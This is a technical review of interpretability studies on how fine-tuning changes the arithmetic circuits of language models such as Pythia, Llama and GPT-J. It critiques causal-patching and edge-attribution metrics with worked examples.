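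Two models of the same size may solve arithmetic differently, so a method found in the stronger one may not explain the weaker one's correct answers. On questions of the form A - B + C, Llama-3-8B gets 29.6% right and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, gets 97.7%. When Mamidanna and colleagues restricted both models to the same route, it reproduced 96.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers but only 31.2% of Llama-3-8B's. They suggest that Llama-3-8B has no consistent way of solving these questions.

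Pythia-6.9B differs from Llama-3-8B even on two-number sums. It gets 58.4% of them right, and its stripped-down version keeps only 62% of those correct answers, even with seven layers for collecting the numbers instead of two. But Pythia-6.9B has the arithmetic heuristics, and Pythia 2.8B must have some mechanism for adding two numbers, since it answers most two-number questions correctly. Fine-tuning could therefore plausibly reuse a two-number adder. Only tests on Pythia 2.8B itself could show whether it can already bring three numbers together or feed a partial sum into that adder.

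Worked examples in the prompt can provide such evidence by making a failing model succeed without changing its weights. Any adder the model then uses must already be in those weights. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025) studies a simple version, in which a model has to learn from examples to add a constant to a number.

Polyakov and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on arithmetic problems with three numbers between 0 and 20. One worked example in the prompt raised its accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%. They then replaced the example with a function vector, a fixed vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts with examples. On questions written in numerals, adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token raised accuracy from 48.6% to 64.3%, the same as a real example. In Llama-3.1-8B, a function vector raised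 accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, while a real example raised it to 76.7%.

The vector averages over several operations, so it is unlikely to contain instructions for any one of them. Polyakov and colleagues think it mostly conveys the format of the answer. They also argue that the format of a worked example matters more than whether its arithmetic is right, but the evidence for this is weaker because changing either one reduced accuracy by a similar amount. On questions that Pythia-12B answers correctly only with the help of an example, accuracy fell from 100% to 37.4% when the example's result was wrong, and to 30.6% when the result was correct but written as a word instead of a numeral.

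Pythia-12B could therefore already do some of the sums it got wrong, and fine-tuning might produce a similar gain just by teaching a model the format. Unfamiliarity with the format is a less likely explanation for Pythia 2.8B's 0.9%, because Stolfo and colleagues' prompts included two worked examples of the operation.

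## Causal patching before and after tuning on three-operand questions

Only one study seems to have patched the same model before and after fine-tuning it on three-number questions. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) initially described the method for two-number questions in *Understanding Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*. The version they published in December 2023, under a new title, also covers Pythia 2.8B on three-number questions. It appears to be the first work to use patching to test whether arithmetic training changes which part of a model matters.

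### How they measured a layer's effect

Stolfo and colleagues patched each MLP layer and each attention block in turn, using pairs of questions with the same wording but different numbers. If the first question were 12 + 7 and the second 30 + 8, they would patch outputs from the run on 30 + 8 into the run on 12 + 7.

The two-operand questions used six templates per operation, from "How much is 12 plus 7?" to "12 + 7 =", with 50 pairs of questions for each template. Operands and answers stayed between 1 and 300 because the tokenizer splits larger numbers into multiple tokens.

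Let $r$ be the correct answer to the first question (19) and $r'$ the correct answer to the second (38). $P$ is the probability the model gives an answer when it runs normally on the first question, and $P^*$ the probability after the patch. The indirect effect of a component is

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

The formula is easier to read after adding 1 to both sides:

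$$IE + 1 = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average of two factors: how many times more probable 38 became, and how many times less probable 19 became. Suppose a patch raises 38 from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers 19 from 0.60 to 0.30. The factors are 5 and 2, their average is 3.5, and the indirect effect is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

To compare whole regions of the network, Stolfo and colleagues define the relative importance of a group of MLPs $M^*$ as its share of the effect of all MLPs $M$:

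$$RI(M^*) = \frac{\sum_{m \in M^*} \log(IE(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m \in M} \log(IE(m) + 1)}$$

The tracked group is the late last-token MLPs, meaning every MLP in the second half of the layers at the final token. The group's share does not include attention.

### The pattern for two numbers

In GPT-J, three components had large effects: early MLP layers at the question's tokens, attention at the last token somewhat before the middle of the network, and later MLP layers at the last token. The effect of these later MLP layers peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operations. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that early layers process the numbers at their own tokens, attention carries them to the end of the prompt, and the late MLPs add the result to the residual stream.

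The late MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect when the two questions differed in their numbers, and 31.4% when they differed in the operator. The share was only 8.7% on questions that ask the model to repeat a number, such as "Paul has 3 apples and 5 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", and 4.2% on factual questions. So these MLPs matter much more for calculating a number than for simply producing one.

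In the same-result control, where both questions have the same correct answer, the share of the late last-token MLPs in GPT-J fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, as expected if these layers carry the result and not just the numbers. Patches at layers 19 and 20 were also the most likely to correct a wrong answer, whereas patches at layers 14 to 17 more often made a right answer wrong.

This is good evidence that the late layers carry the result, although the formula may exaggerate the drop. With a single answer, a patch that multiplies its probability by $x$ gives

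$$IE + 1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x}\right)$$

which is never below 1, so any change counts as an effect, whether it helps or hurts. Small changes also count for much less than before. In the ordinary comparison, after taking logarithms, a patch that doubles one answer and halves the other weighs about 7 times as much as one that shifts both by a factor of 1.1. In the same-result comparison, a doubling weighs about 49 times as much as a change by a factor of 1.1. A site whose effect is spread thinly over many layers would therefore lose some of its share even if it carried no information about the result.

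### Pythia before and after training

The three-number questions came from 29 templates, one for each combination of two operations that the study distinguished. Most read like "What is the product of 9 minus 4 and 3?" or "How much is 40 divided by the ratio between 8 and 2?" Stolfo and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples of numbers per template for training. Two passes through these questions, in batches of eight, came to 7,250 updates and took about an hour on one graphics processor. The patching experiments used the same templates but none of the training questions, so the rise from 0.9% to 39.7% is a gain on new numbers in familiar sentences.

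Before fine-tuning, only the early MLPs at the number tokens and the final-layer MLP at the last token stood out. After fine-tuning, a broader site appeared in the middle and later layers at the last token, where the site for two-number questions had been. The figures below are from the study, except for the last column, which is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Share of late last-token MLPs | Share with the result held fixed | Drop |
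|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two numbers | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% | 89% |
| Pythia 2.8B, two numbers | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 87% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, untuned | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, tuned | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% | 45% |

The second row is the strongest evidence for reuse. In the untuned model, the late last-token MLPs already accounted for 43.2% of the effect on two-number questions, so they were useful for arithmetic before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made them matter more on three-number questions, where they had mattered little. This looks like reuse at the level of layers, although even after training their share on three-number questions is not much more than half their share on two-number questions.

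But "late last-token MLPs" covers half the depth of the network, so a rise in the group's share could mean either that fine-tuning built a second adder a few layers above the old one or that the old adder received better inputs. Wang and colleagues compared extracted circuits instead and also found added nodes mostly in the middle and later layers, which leaves the same ambiguity.

The late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, which means their effect grew by a factor of 2.1 relative to that of all other MLPs. The percentages don't show whether the late MLPs became about twice as influential or the others became about half as influential. They also come from a single tuned model and have no error bars.

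### Does the tuned site still carry the result?

Holding the result fixed removes 87% of the late MLPs' share of the effect for two numbers, but only 45% for three numbers after training. Training increased the ordinary share by a factor of 1.8 and the share with the result fixed by a factor of 2.0, so by this measure it did not make these layers more specific to the result. The share still falls when the result is fixed, which Stolfo and colleagues take as support for their account. This does suggest that the tuned layers carry some information about the result, but they evidently also carry a good deal of other information, or carry the result less cleanly.

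Partial results would explain this. Take 12 + 7 + 5 and 2 + 8 + 14, which both make 24. A model that works from left to right holds 19 in the first case and 10 in the second. If the late MLPs write that partial sum, then patching replaces 19 with 10, and the model may then add 5 and answer 15, even though both prompts have the same final result. A site like this could be a working two-number adder that now does the first half of a longer calculation. Researchers have decoded such intermediate results at the last token in some untuned models, but nobody seems to have looked for them in the tuned Pythia.

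Wrong answers could have the same effect. The tuned model still gets about 60% of the questions wrong, so it will often give different answers to two questions with the same correct result. Its late MLPs could then carry the model's own answer and still disturb the output when patched. Wrong answers are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because accuracy and the size of the drop have no simple relationship across these models. Pythia gets 40% of two-number questions wrong and shows a drop of 87% on them, while LLaMA 7B gets only 2.8% wrong and shows a drop of 79%.

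The late MLPs may instead be passing on the numbers themselves, perhaps because the third number arrives late and the layers are still processing it. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more informative test would be to patch the tuned model between questions with the same partial result but different final results, and between questions with the same final result but different partial results.

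### What a score for correct answers can miss

The indirect effect tracks the probabilities of two correct answers. A model that gets 99% of the questions wrong usually gives neither of them.

If untuned Pythia ignored the third number, it would answer 19 to 12 + 7 + 5 and 38 to 30 + 8 + 2. A patch in the late MLPs might then change its answer from 19 to 38. But the formula uses only the probabilities of the correct answers, 24 and 40, which would hardly move, so it would give the late MLPs an effect close to zero. They would seem to emerge only once the model's answers became correct, even though they were fully active before tuning, adding two of the three numbers. Pythia may not make this particular mistake, but scoring the patches by the answers it actually gave would show, with little extra work, whether the late MLPs were already active.

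Researchers often avoid this problem by patching only on questions the model answers correctly. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), for example, keeps only pairs in which the unmodified model answers both questions correctly, so that its ordinary errors do not confound the result. Untuned Pythia is only 0.9% accurate, so if successes were independent, about one pair in 12,000 would qualify under this rule, compared with roughly one in six after training.

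### Dividing by a probability near zero

The formula also divides by probabilities, which can be tiny in a failing model. Suppose, in an invented example, that patching the late MLPs in either model makes $r'$ five times as probable and $r$ one fifth as probable. Patching a component elsewhere adds an accidental 0.0004 to the probability of $r'$ and does not change the probability of $r$.

| | Untuned model | Tuned model |
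|---|---|---|
| Late patch: probability of $r'$ | 0.0002 → 0.0010 | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Late patch: probability of $r$ | 0.0010 → 0.0002 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Indirect effect of the late patch | 4 | 4 |
| Other patch: probability of $r'$ | 0.0002 → 0.0006 | 0.0400 → 0.0404 |
| Indirect effect of the other patch | 1 | 0.005 |
| Share of the late MLPs | 70% | 99.7% |

The late patch gets the same score in both models, although it moves the probability by 16 percentage points in the tuned model and by less than a tenth of a point in the untuned model, where another answer remains the most likely throughout. The accidental shift is also the same size in both models, but in the untuned model it triples a tiny probability, so it counts as a substantial effect and makes up 30% of the total. The late MLPs' share therefore rises from 70% to nearly 100% after training, even though their own indirect effect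 doesn't change.

The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. The answer $r'$ is wrong for the question the model is answering, so a confident tuned model may give it a probability of 0.0001, which the accidental shift then multiplies by five. One cannot say in advance whether the rise from 13.5% to 24.7% is too large or too small.

Averaging could make this worse. Suppose 99 pairs of questions each give an indirect effect of 0.5, and in the 100th the probability of $r'$ rises from one in a million to one in a thousand while the probability of $r$ stays the same. That pair's indirect effect is 499.5, which raises the average over all 100 pairs to 5.5. Taking logarithms before averaging would reduce that pair's influence, but the paper does not state which comes first.

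Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis with differences in log probability and found the same sites, but they did this for GPT-J on two-operand questions, which the model usually answers correctly. Running the same analysis on Pythia would help with outliers but not with the basic problem. A difference of logarithms still measures a ratio, so the late patch in the table would again have the same score in both models.

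Raw probabilities have the opposite problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same internal change would therefore look smaller in a model that rarely succeeds than in one that often does. The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model seem to matter. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the MLPs at the subject's last token looked considerably more important when scored by probability than by logit difference.

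### Too few numbers at the last token

If the late MLPs did little on three-number questions before training, the numbers may not have reached them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, examined this in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model that does well on two-number questions but got at most 12% right on questions like "Please calculate 75 + 16 - 48 =". They applied the logit lens at the last token after each attention layer and counted how many of the three numbers ever appeared as the top token. In 62% of the questions, at most one did.

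If the same is true of Pythia, fine-tuning could have helped by training attention to deliver the missing numbers to MLPs that could already combine them, which would be rewiring. However, the decoding evidence is shaky. On two-number questions, Baeumel and colleagues found that when one number ranked first in the decoding, the other usually did not, yet GPT-NeoX still answered well. They suggest that the model holds the other number in a less explicit form. If so, it may also hold two of three numbers that way, and counting the numbers that can be decoded would be weak evidence of what is missing.

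Stolfo and colleagues mapped the effects of attention in Pythia before and after fine-tuning, but they computed shares only for MLPs, so the MLPs' rise from 13.5% to 24.7% can't be compared with a figure for attention.

### LLaMA and Goat

The study also compares LLaMA 7B with Goat, which Liu and Low (2023) made by fine-tuning LLaMA on synthetic arithmetic. Goat reached near-perfect accuracy on addition and subtraction of large numbers. This extensive arithmetic training barely changed the late last-token MLPs' share of the effect. On two-number questions, their share was 36.1% in LLaMA 7B and 33.5% in Goat. With the result held fixed, it was 7.5% and 7.4%, respectively.

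The choice of questions limits how much this result supports reuse. LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so Stolfo and colleagues restricted the test to questions with one-digit answers. LLaMA already got 97.2% of those right. Goat got 85.6%, mainly because its accuracy on division was 54.0%, compared with LLaMA's 88.7%. Goat's new skill is arithmetic with large numbers, which the test leaves out. The comparison therefore shows that training can preserve the layers behind an old skill, but gives no evidence about which layers the new skill uses.

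### From layers to neurons

Stolfo and colleagues compared the top neurons for different tasks in GPT-J. They did not compare Pythia's top neurons before and after training, which would have given direct evidence on whether the emerging site was the old one.

A study of instruction tuning suggests that fine-tuning on arithmetic could either reuse an existing circuit or create a new one. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) ranks the 200 most important neurons for refusing requests, naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects in two small models, before and after instruction tuning. The important neurons were in similar layers both times, but only 8.5% to 29% of them were the same. The paper concludes that fine-tuning "replaces the circuit". That is too strong, because chance would give less than one shared neuron in 200, and a neuron can drop out of the top 200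 without losing its function. Still, finding the same layers active is not enough to show that the same neurons are involved.

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) followed individual neurons through fine-tuning on arithmetic. They trained 32 copies of Llama-7B on two-digit arithmetic, including sums with negative answers, which the model handled badly. Each copy had LoRA in a different attention layer. Accuracy rose from 63% to about 90% when LoRA was in one of layers 1 to 9, and by less when it was in a deeper layer.

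They then compared how strongly the important late neurons fired in the original and tuned models. The top 50 neurons fired 42% more strongly on average with LoRA in layers 1 to 9, and 2% more strongly with LoRA in layers 17 to 30. On "3 + 5 =", however, the neuron that contributed most in the original model fired less strongly in four of the five tuned models they examined. This neuron is in layer 28 and promotes "8". In general, the training reweighted existing neurons so that they responded more.

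A pruning test supports this. Yu and Ananiadou deleted about 95% of the MLP neurons in layers 17 to 31, keeping those their method marked as important, and then trained LoRA in layer 9. The pruned model reached 82.3%, compared with 89.3% for the tuned model without pruning. When they instead kept the same number of randomly chosen neurons, the model reached 17.1%.

However, LoRA in an attention layer leaves every MLP weight frozen, so no MLP neuron could acquire a new input pattern or a new output. The tuned model had to reuse the late neurons, whatever the task. The experiment shows that reuse is enough for a large gain on two-number questions, which the original model could mostly answer already, but it cannot tell us what happens when training can change the MLPs and the model starts from 0.9% accuracy.

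### Work since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Pythia experiment in 2025 or 2026, and the nearest successors each lack a part of it. *Towards Analysis and Interpretation of Large Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2024), a four-page paper, applies the same kind of causal analysis to more complex arithmetic. It reports, as a preliminary result, that attention channels information from the middle layers to the final token, but its summary does not mention fine-tuning. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trains Pythia-1B, which starts at 0% accuracy on sums of four numbers, for up to 200,000 steps. It tracks the order in which the model learns the digits but does not use patching.

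*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tries a more direct method on sums that the model works out in writing. It inserts internal states from one stage of training into the model from another stage, at layers 27 and 28, to test whether the later layers of one can use a carry computed by the earlier layers of the other. A transfer between the two models on the same sum controls for damage from the swap itself. If a method like this worked on Pythia, it could show whether the untuned model's late layers can finish a calculation that the tuned model's early layers began. The evidence so far comes from 15 natural pairs of problems, and the controlled version of the check failed.

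## Comparing the circuits extracted before and after tuning

Stolfo and colleagues patched whole layers, which shows where in the network the model computes the answer but not which components pass information to each other. To look for rewiring, researchers need a method that scores edges, the connections between components. They can then extract a circuit from the model before and after tuning and compare the two.

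### How to score 80,000 edges

The most direct way to score an edge is to patch that edge alone and see how far the output moves. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and an MLP layer. If every component has one edge to every component in a later layer, then adding the model's input and output gives about 80,600 edges, each of which would need its own run for every prompt. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from a few runs:

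1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "12 + 7 =", and store what every edge carries.
2. Do the same for a corrupted prompt, such as "12 - 7 =".
3. Choose a loss, which is a number measuring how far the output has moved, and compute its gradient at every edge. The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in what the edge carries, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all edges together.
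4. For each edge, multiply the difference between the two stored values by the gradient. The product estimates how much the loss would change if one really patched that edge.
5. Rank the edges by the size of this estimate and keep the top ones.

Step 3 is the least reliable because a gradient gives the slope at only a single point. The loss is often the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the loss compares the output with the model's own output on the clean prompt, it is at its minimum on that prompt, so the slope and the score are zero for every edge.

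Wang and colleagues therefore use a variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024. It averages the gradient over $m$ points on the path from the clean value to the corrupted one:

$$\Delta L(E) \approx \left| (\mathbf{e}_{\text{corr}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_k} L(x) \right|$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{corr}}$ are the values on the two prompts, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the $k$-th point between them. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and the loss is the square of that number. Patching the edge would raise the loss from 0 to 4, but the simple method gives a score of 0 because the slope at 0 is zero. The slopes at the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 average 2.4, which gives a score of 2.4 × 2 = 4.8.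 This is too high, but much closer to 4 than the simple method's score. Wang and colleagues also use five points.

*EAP-GP* reports that gradient-based scores can saturate, meaning they stop responding to changes in the input and become unreliable. If the scores saturate more in the tuned model than in the untuned one, the two rankings will differ for that reason alone.

The corrupted prompt also limits what the circuit can contain. An edge that carries the same thing on both prompts has a difference of zero, so it scores zero. For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues corrupt the operation and keep the numbers the same. An edge that only brings "12" to the last token therefore scores zero, even though the model can't add without it. The method finds only the part of the computation that depends on whether the prompt has a plus or a minus.

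### What changed in Pythia-1.4B

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. The untuned model answered between 15.7% and 39.75% of the questions correctly, depending on the task, and full fine-tuning raised this to between 79.2% and 100%. For these figures, the addition task used numbers up to 300. For the circuit comparison, they mainly trained with LoRA, extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. They extracted the circuits using prompts from the 20% of the data held out of training.

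They then calculated a change rate for edges. For each step from one checkpoint to the next, they counted the edges that entered or left the circuit, divided by the number of edges in the initial circuit, and averaged the results over all steps. If the initial circuit has 4,000 edges and one step adds 200 and removes 200, that step counts as 10%. They calculated the rate for nodes in the same way. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes in the three tasks that the main text covers. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning and with two other parameter-efficient training methods. On addition and subtraction, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B showed the same pattern, with the largest changes in OPT-6.7B. Added nodes were mostly in the middle and later layers, while added and removed edges were mostly in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed.

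These details are from the preprint. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' ICML 2025 version makes the same claim about nodes and edges.

The location of the changes may differ between models and tasks. In a Brown University thesis, Xilin Wang tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on biomedical questions and found that the circuits shifted towards earlier layers. MLP layers appeared consistently in the circuits before and after tuning, while the attention heads varied.

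Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the edges into a new circuit. But a transformer's components all share the residual stream, so all 80,600 edges exist before any training. An "added" edge is one whose score has risen into the top 5%. The score may have risen from zero, which would suggest rewiring, or from just below the cut-off.

### A strength change that looks like rewiring

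Suppose a network has two attention heads, A and B, two MLP layers, C and D, and an output. The circuit consists of the five highest-scoring of the network's eight edges. If fine-tuning only doubles the strength of C's output, the score of the edge from C to the output doubles. The scores of the edges into C also double, because whatever C receives now has twice the effect on the loss.

| Edge | Score before | In the circuit? | Score after | In the circuit? |
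|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | 10 | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| D → output | 9 | Yes | 9 | Yes |
| C → output | 8 | Yes | 16 | Yes |
| A → D | 7 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| B → D | 5 | Yes | 5 | **No** |
| B → C | 4 | No | 8 | **Yes** |
| A → output | 2 | No | 2 | No |
| B → output | 1 | No | 1 | No |

The edge from B to C has replaced the edge from B to D in the circuit, so two of the eight edges have changed status. This change is due only to reweighting. Every component computes what it did before, and B still sends exactly the same information to D, with the same effect. Comparing the two circuits would therefore wrongly suggest that fine-tuning disconnected B from D and connected it to C instead.

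With a fixed cut-off score of 4.5, the same training would have added one edge and removed none. The fixed share can also obscure a change, since the circuit would stay the same if training doubled every score in the table.

No node has entered or left. B lost one edge but gained another, and D still has two. A node drops out only when it loses all its edges, so nodes are bound to change less than edges. The effect should be large in the real model, where 5% of 80,600 edges is about 4,000, shared among 410 nodes. Each edge touches two nodes, so a node has about 20 edges in the circuit on average. Important nodes will have many more and unimportant ones fewer, but most would stay in the circuit even if many of their edges changed. The finding that edges change two to three times as much as nodes is therefore expected under reweighting, rewiring or new formation, and even from noise in the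 scores.

The change rate also adds up the changes between consecutive checkpoints, so an edge near the cut-off that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice, although the final circuit is the same as the first. The preprint does compare the first and last circuits directly, in diagrams that mark added and removed edges, but these show only whether an edge is in the circuit, not its score. Plotting each edge's score before tuning against its score afterwards would be much more informative. Many of the added edges should start near zero under rewiring, but most should start just below the cut-off under reweighting.

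Edges can also stay in the circuit while what they carry changes. If fine-tuning gave MLP layer C a completely new function, the edge from A to C could still stay near the top of the list. Comparing the edges alone therefore can't prove whether fine-tuning reused a mechanism or created a new one.

### Faithful circuits in a model that gets the answer wrong

Before tuning, the circuit for addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100 had a faithfulness of 77.52%. Faithfulness was above 80% for the other four tasks and above 70% for addition with larger numbers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds valid circuits even in a model that performs badly.

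The preprint doesn't make clear what the percentage measures. It uses KL divergence as the metric and divides by the full model's score, but the full model's divergence from itself is zero, and dividing by zero is undefined. The score must therefore compare the output with something else, perhaps the output on the corrupted prompt.

A circuit can score well on any faithfulness metric by reproducing the model's wrong answers. Suppose the untuned model spreads its probability over small numbers for "61 - 45 =" and over larger ones for "61 + 45 =". A circuit that only reproduces this shift could be very faithful without doing any subtraction. Fine-tuning might then replace that rough guess with an adder that the model already had but didn't use on these prompts. The circuit's edges would change a lot even though the adder was reused.

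Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were stable. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for instance changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and extracted the circuit again. They then measured its overlap with the original by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The untuned model's circuits were much more stable than those of a randomly initialised model, so pretraining has left some consistent structure that responds to these prompts. That structure need not compute the exact answer, because a circuit that recognises the format of the question or guesses the rough size of the answer would also be stable.

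Comparing the circuits only on questions that the untuned model already answers correctly would remove part of the difficulty. If the circuit changed on those questions as well, a switch from wrong answers to right ones could not be the reason. This comparison is practical for addition up to 100, where the untuned model gets 46.9% right, or around 470 of the 1,000 held-out questions. It is much less practical for questions with three numbers.

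### (61 - 45) × 45

The study's closest task to multi-operand arithmetic uses two-step questions like (61 - 45) × 45. The untuned model answered 0.9% of them correctly. Pythia 2.8B coincidentally had the same accuracy on Stolfo and colleagues' three-number questions. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the two-step task was between 59.6% and 67.2%, depending on the LoRA variant.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the circuit for this two-step task resembles a combination of the circuits for its steps. They merged the addition/subtraction circuit with the multiplication/division circuit into a "union circuit" and counted how many of its highest-scoring edges were also among the two-step circuit's highest-scoring edges.

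| Circuits compared | Shared among the top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

Two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about 12, so all of these overlaps are far above chance. Even addition/subtraction and sequences share 286 edges. All the tasks involve reading numbers and producing a number, which probably accounts for many of the shared edges.

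The preprint doesn't specify which models the circuits came from, so it's unclear whether this is good evidence that the model solves the two-step task by reusing the single-step circuits.

If all the circuits came from the untuned model, the two-step circuit describes a model that is wrong 99% of the time. The overlap would then show only that this model processes similar prompts in similar ways, not what fine-tuning did. If the circuits came from models tuned separately on each task, the overlap would show that different training runs arrive at similar edges, which pretraining may have supplied or each run may have built separately. Only comparing single-step circuits from the untuned model with the two-step circuit from the tuned model would give direct evidence about reuse. Wang and colleagues must have had circuits from before and after tuning, since one of their experiments needs both.

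The comparison also favours the union circuit because it draws on the strongest edges of two circuits and so has two chances to match, while the other rows compare one single-step circuit with another. A fairer control would merge two circuits irrelevant to the task, such as those for sequences and least common multiples, and compare that union with the two-step circuit. Comparing each single-step circuit with the two-step circuit separately would also help, because the 470 shared edges might come almost entirely from multiplication and division.

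If the whole dataset follows the preprint's two examples of corrupted prompts for the two-step task, the circuit extracted for that task leaves out the first step. Both examples change only the last number. In one, (43 - 7) × 21 becomes (43 - 7) × 88, so the first step gives 36 in both versions. Every edge that carries only 43, 7 or 36 therefore has the same value in both runs and gets a score of zero. That includes the edge that would deliver 36 to the multiplier, the edge that matters most for deciding whether fine-tuning connected an existing subtractor to an existing multiplier.

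A faithfulness test would not detect the omission. In the version that Tigges and colleagues use, edges outside the circuit take their values from the corrupted prompt, which also contains 43 - 7, so the circuit would receive 36 without having to compute it. Changing the 43 or the 7 instead would make the first step detectable. Changing both so that the difference stays at 36 would separate the effects of the original numbers from those of the intermediate result.

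### Using the changed edges to guide training

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuits could guide fine-tuning. They found the five layers whose edges changed most during fine-tuning, then trained again from the start with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on the two-step task was 67.2% with these layers, 65.5% with layers chosen from the union circuit, and 62.3% with five layers chosen at random.

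The changed edges therefore seem to indicate which layers are useful to train. The margin over randomly selected layers is less certain, because for most of the single-step tasks the settings include a higher learning rate in the selected layers, and the preprint doesn't state whether the random ones also got it. Even a reliable gain wouldn't favour either explanation, since extra capacity in a layer could help the model build a new circuit there or strengthen an existing one.

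### Why earlier studies found less change

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2024) studies fine-tuning on indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example of John, Mary and the drink. According to Wang and colleagues, this fine-tuning mainly strengthened the existing circuit and added a few components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) likewise reports that a model uses the same circuit to track objects before and after tuning.

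Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the earlier studies chose tasks the models could already do. This fits indirect object identification, where GPT-2 gets about 98% of the questions right. Wang and colleagues add that some of the earlier work tuned on general data rather than on the task itself.

It is plausible that poor initial performance causes the reorganisation, and the preprint's experiments could test this. The untuned model's accuracy on addition and subtraction falls from 46.9% with numbers up to 100 to 9.9% with numbers up to 500. If the explanation is right, the change rate should rise steadily as the range of numbers widens. The preprint plots the rates for these ranges but does not discuss whether they rise in this way. It comments only that the edges of the tuned circuits become more concentrated as the numbers get larger.

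The method used to extract the circuit may also explain some of the disagreement. In the invented network above, the same training appeared to swap edges when the circuit kept a fixed share of them, but to add a single edge when it kept every edge above a fixed cut-off. One would want to measure arithmetic and indirect object identification with the same procedure in the same model before concluding that they respond differently to fine-tuning.

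### The same edges count, on questions both models can answer

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, January 2026) avoids some of these problems, although it concerns a much bigger change than fine-tuning on arithmetic. It compares ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with versions that other researchers had retrained as masked diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Dream was retrained from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B.

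For each task and pair of models, they selected 500 questions that both models answered correctly, then used EAP-IG to extract the top 1,000 edges from each model. Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and completing a year so that it is later than a given one, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and in semantic infilling it supplies a missing phrase. The counts of shared edges below are converted from the Jaccard similarities in the paper, and the average depth is the layer around which the scores centre.

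| Task | Pair | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Average depth, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen/Dream | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen/Dream | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
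| Semantic infilling | Qwen/Dream | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves the old mechanism where it suits the new way of generating text and reorganises it where it doesn't. The shift in depth supports this better than the edges do. Qwen and Dream share more edges on semantic infilling, supposedly a reorganised task, than on indirect object identification, supposedly a preserved one. Which edges appeared also depended on how many were kept, while the shift in depth persisted at every size from 50 to 1,000 edges. Kong and colleagues therefore describe their lists as summaries of the highest-scoring connections, not as complete circuits. The same caution would apply to the arithmetic study.

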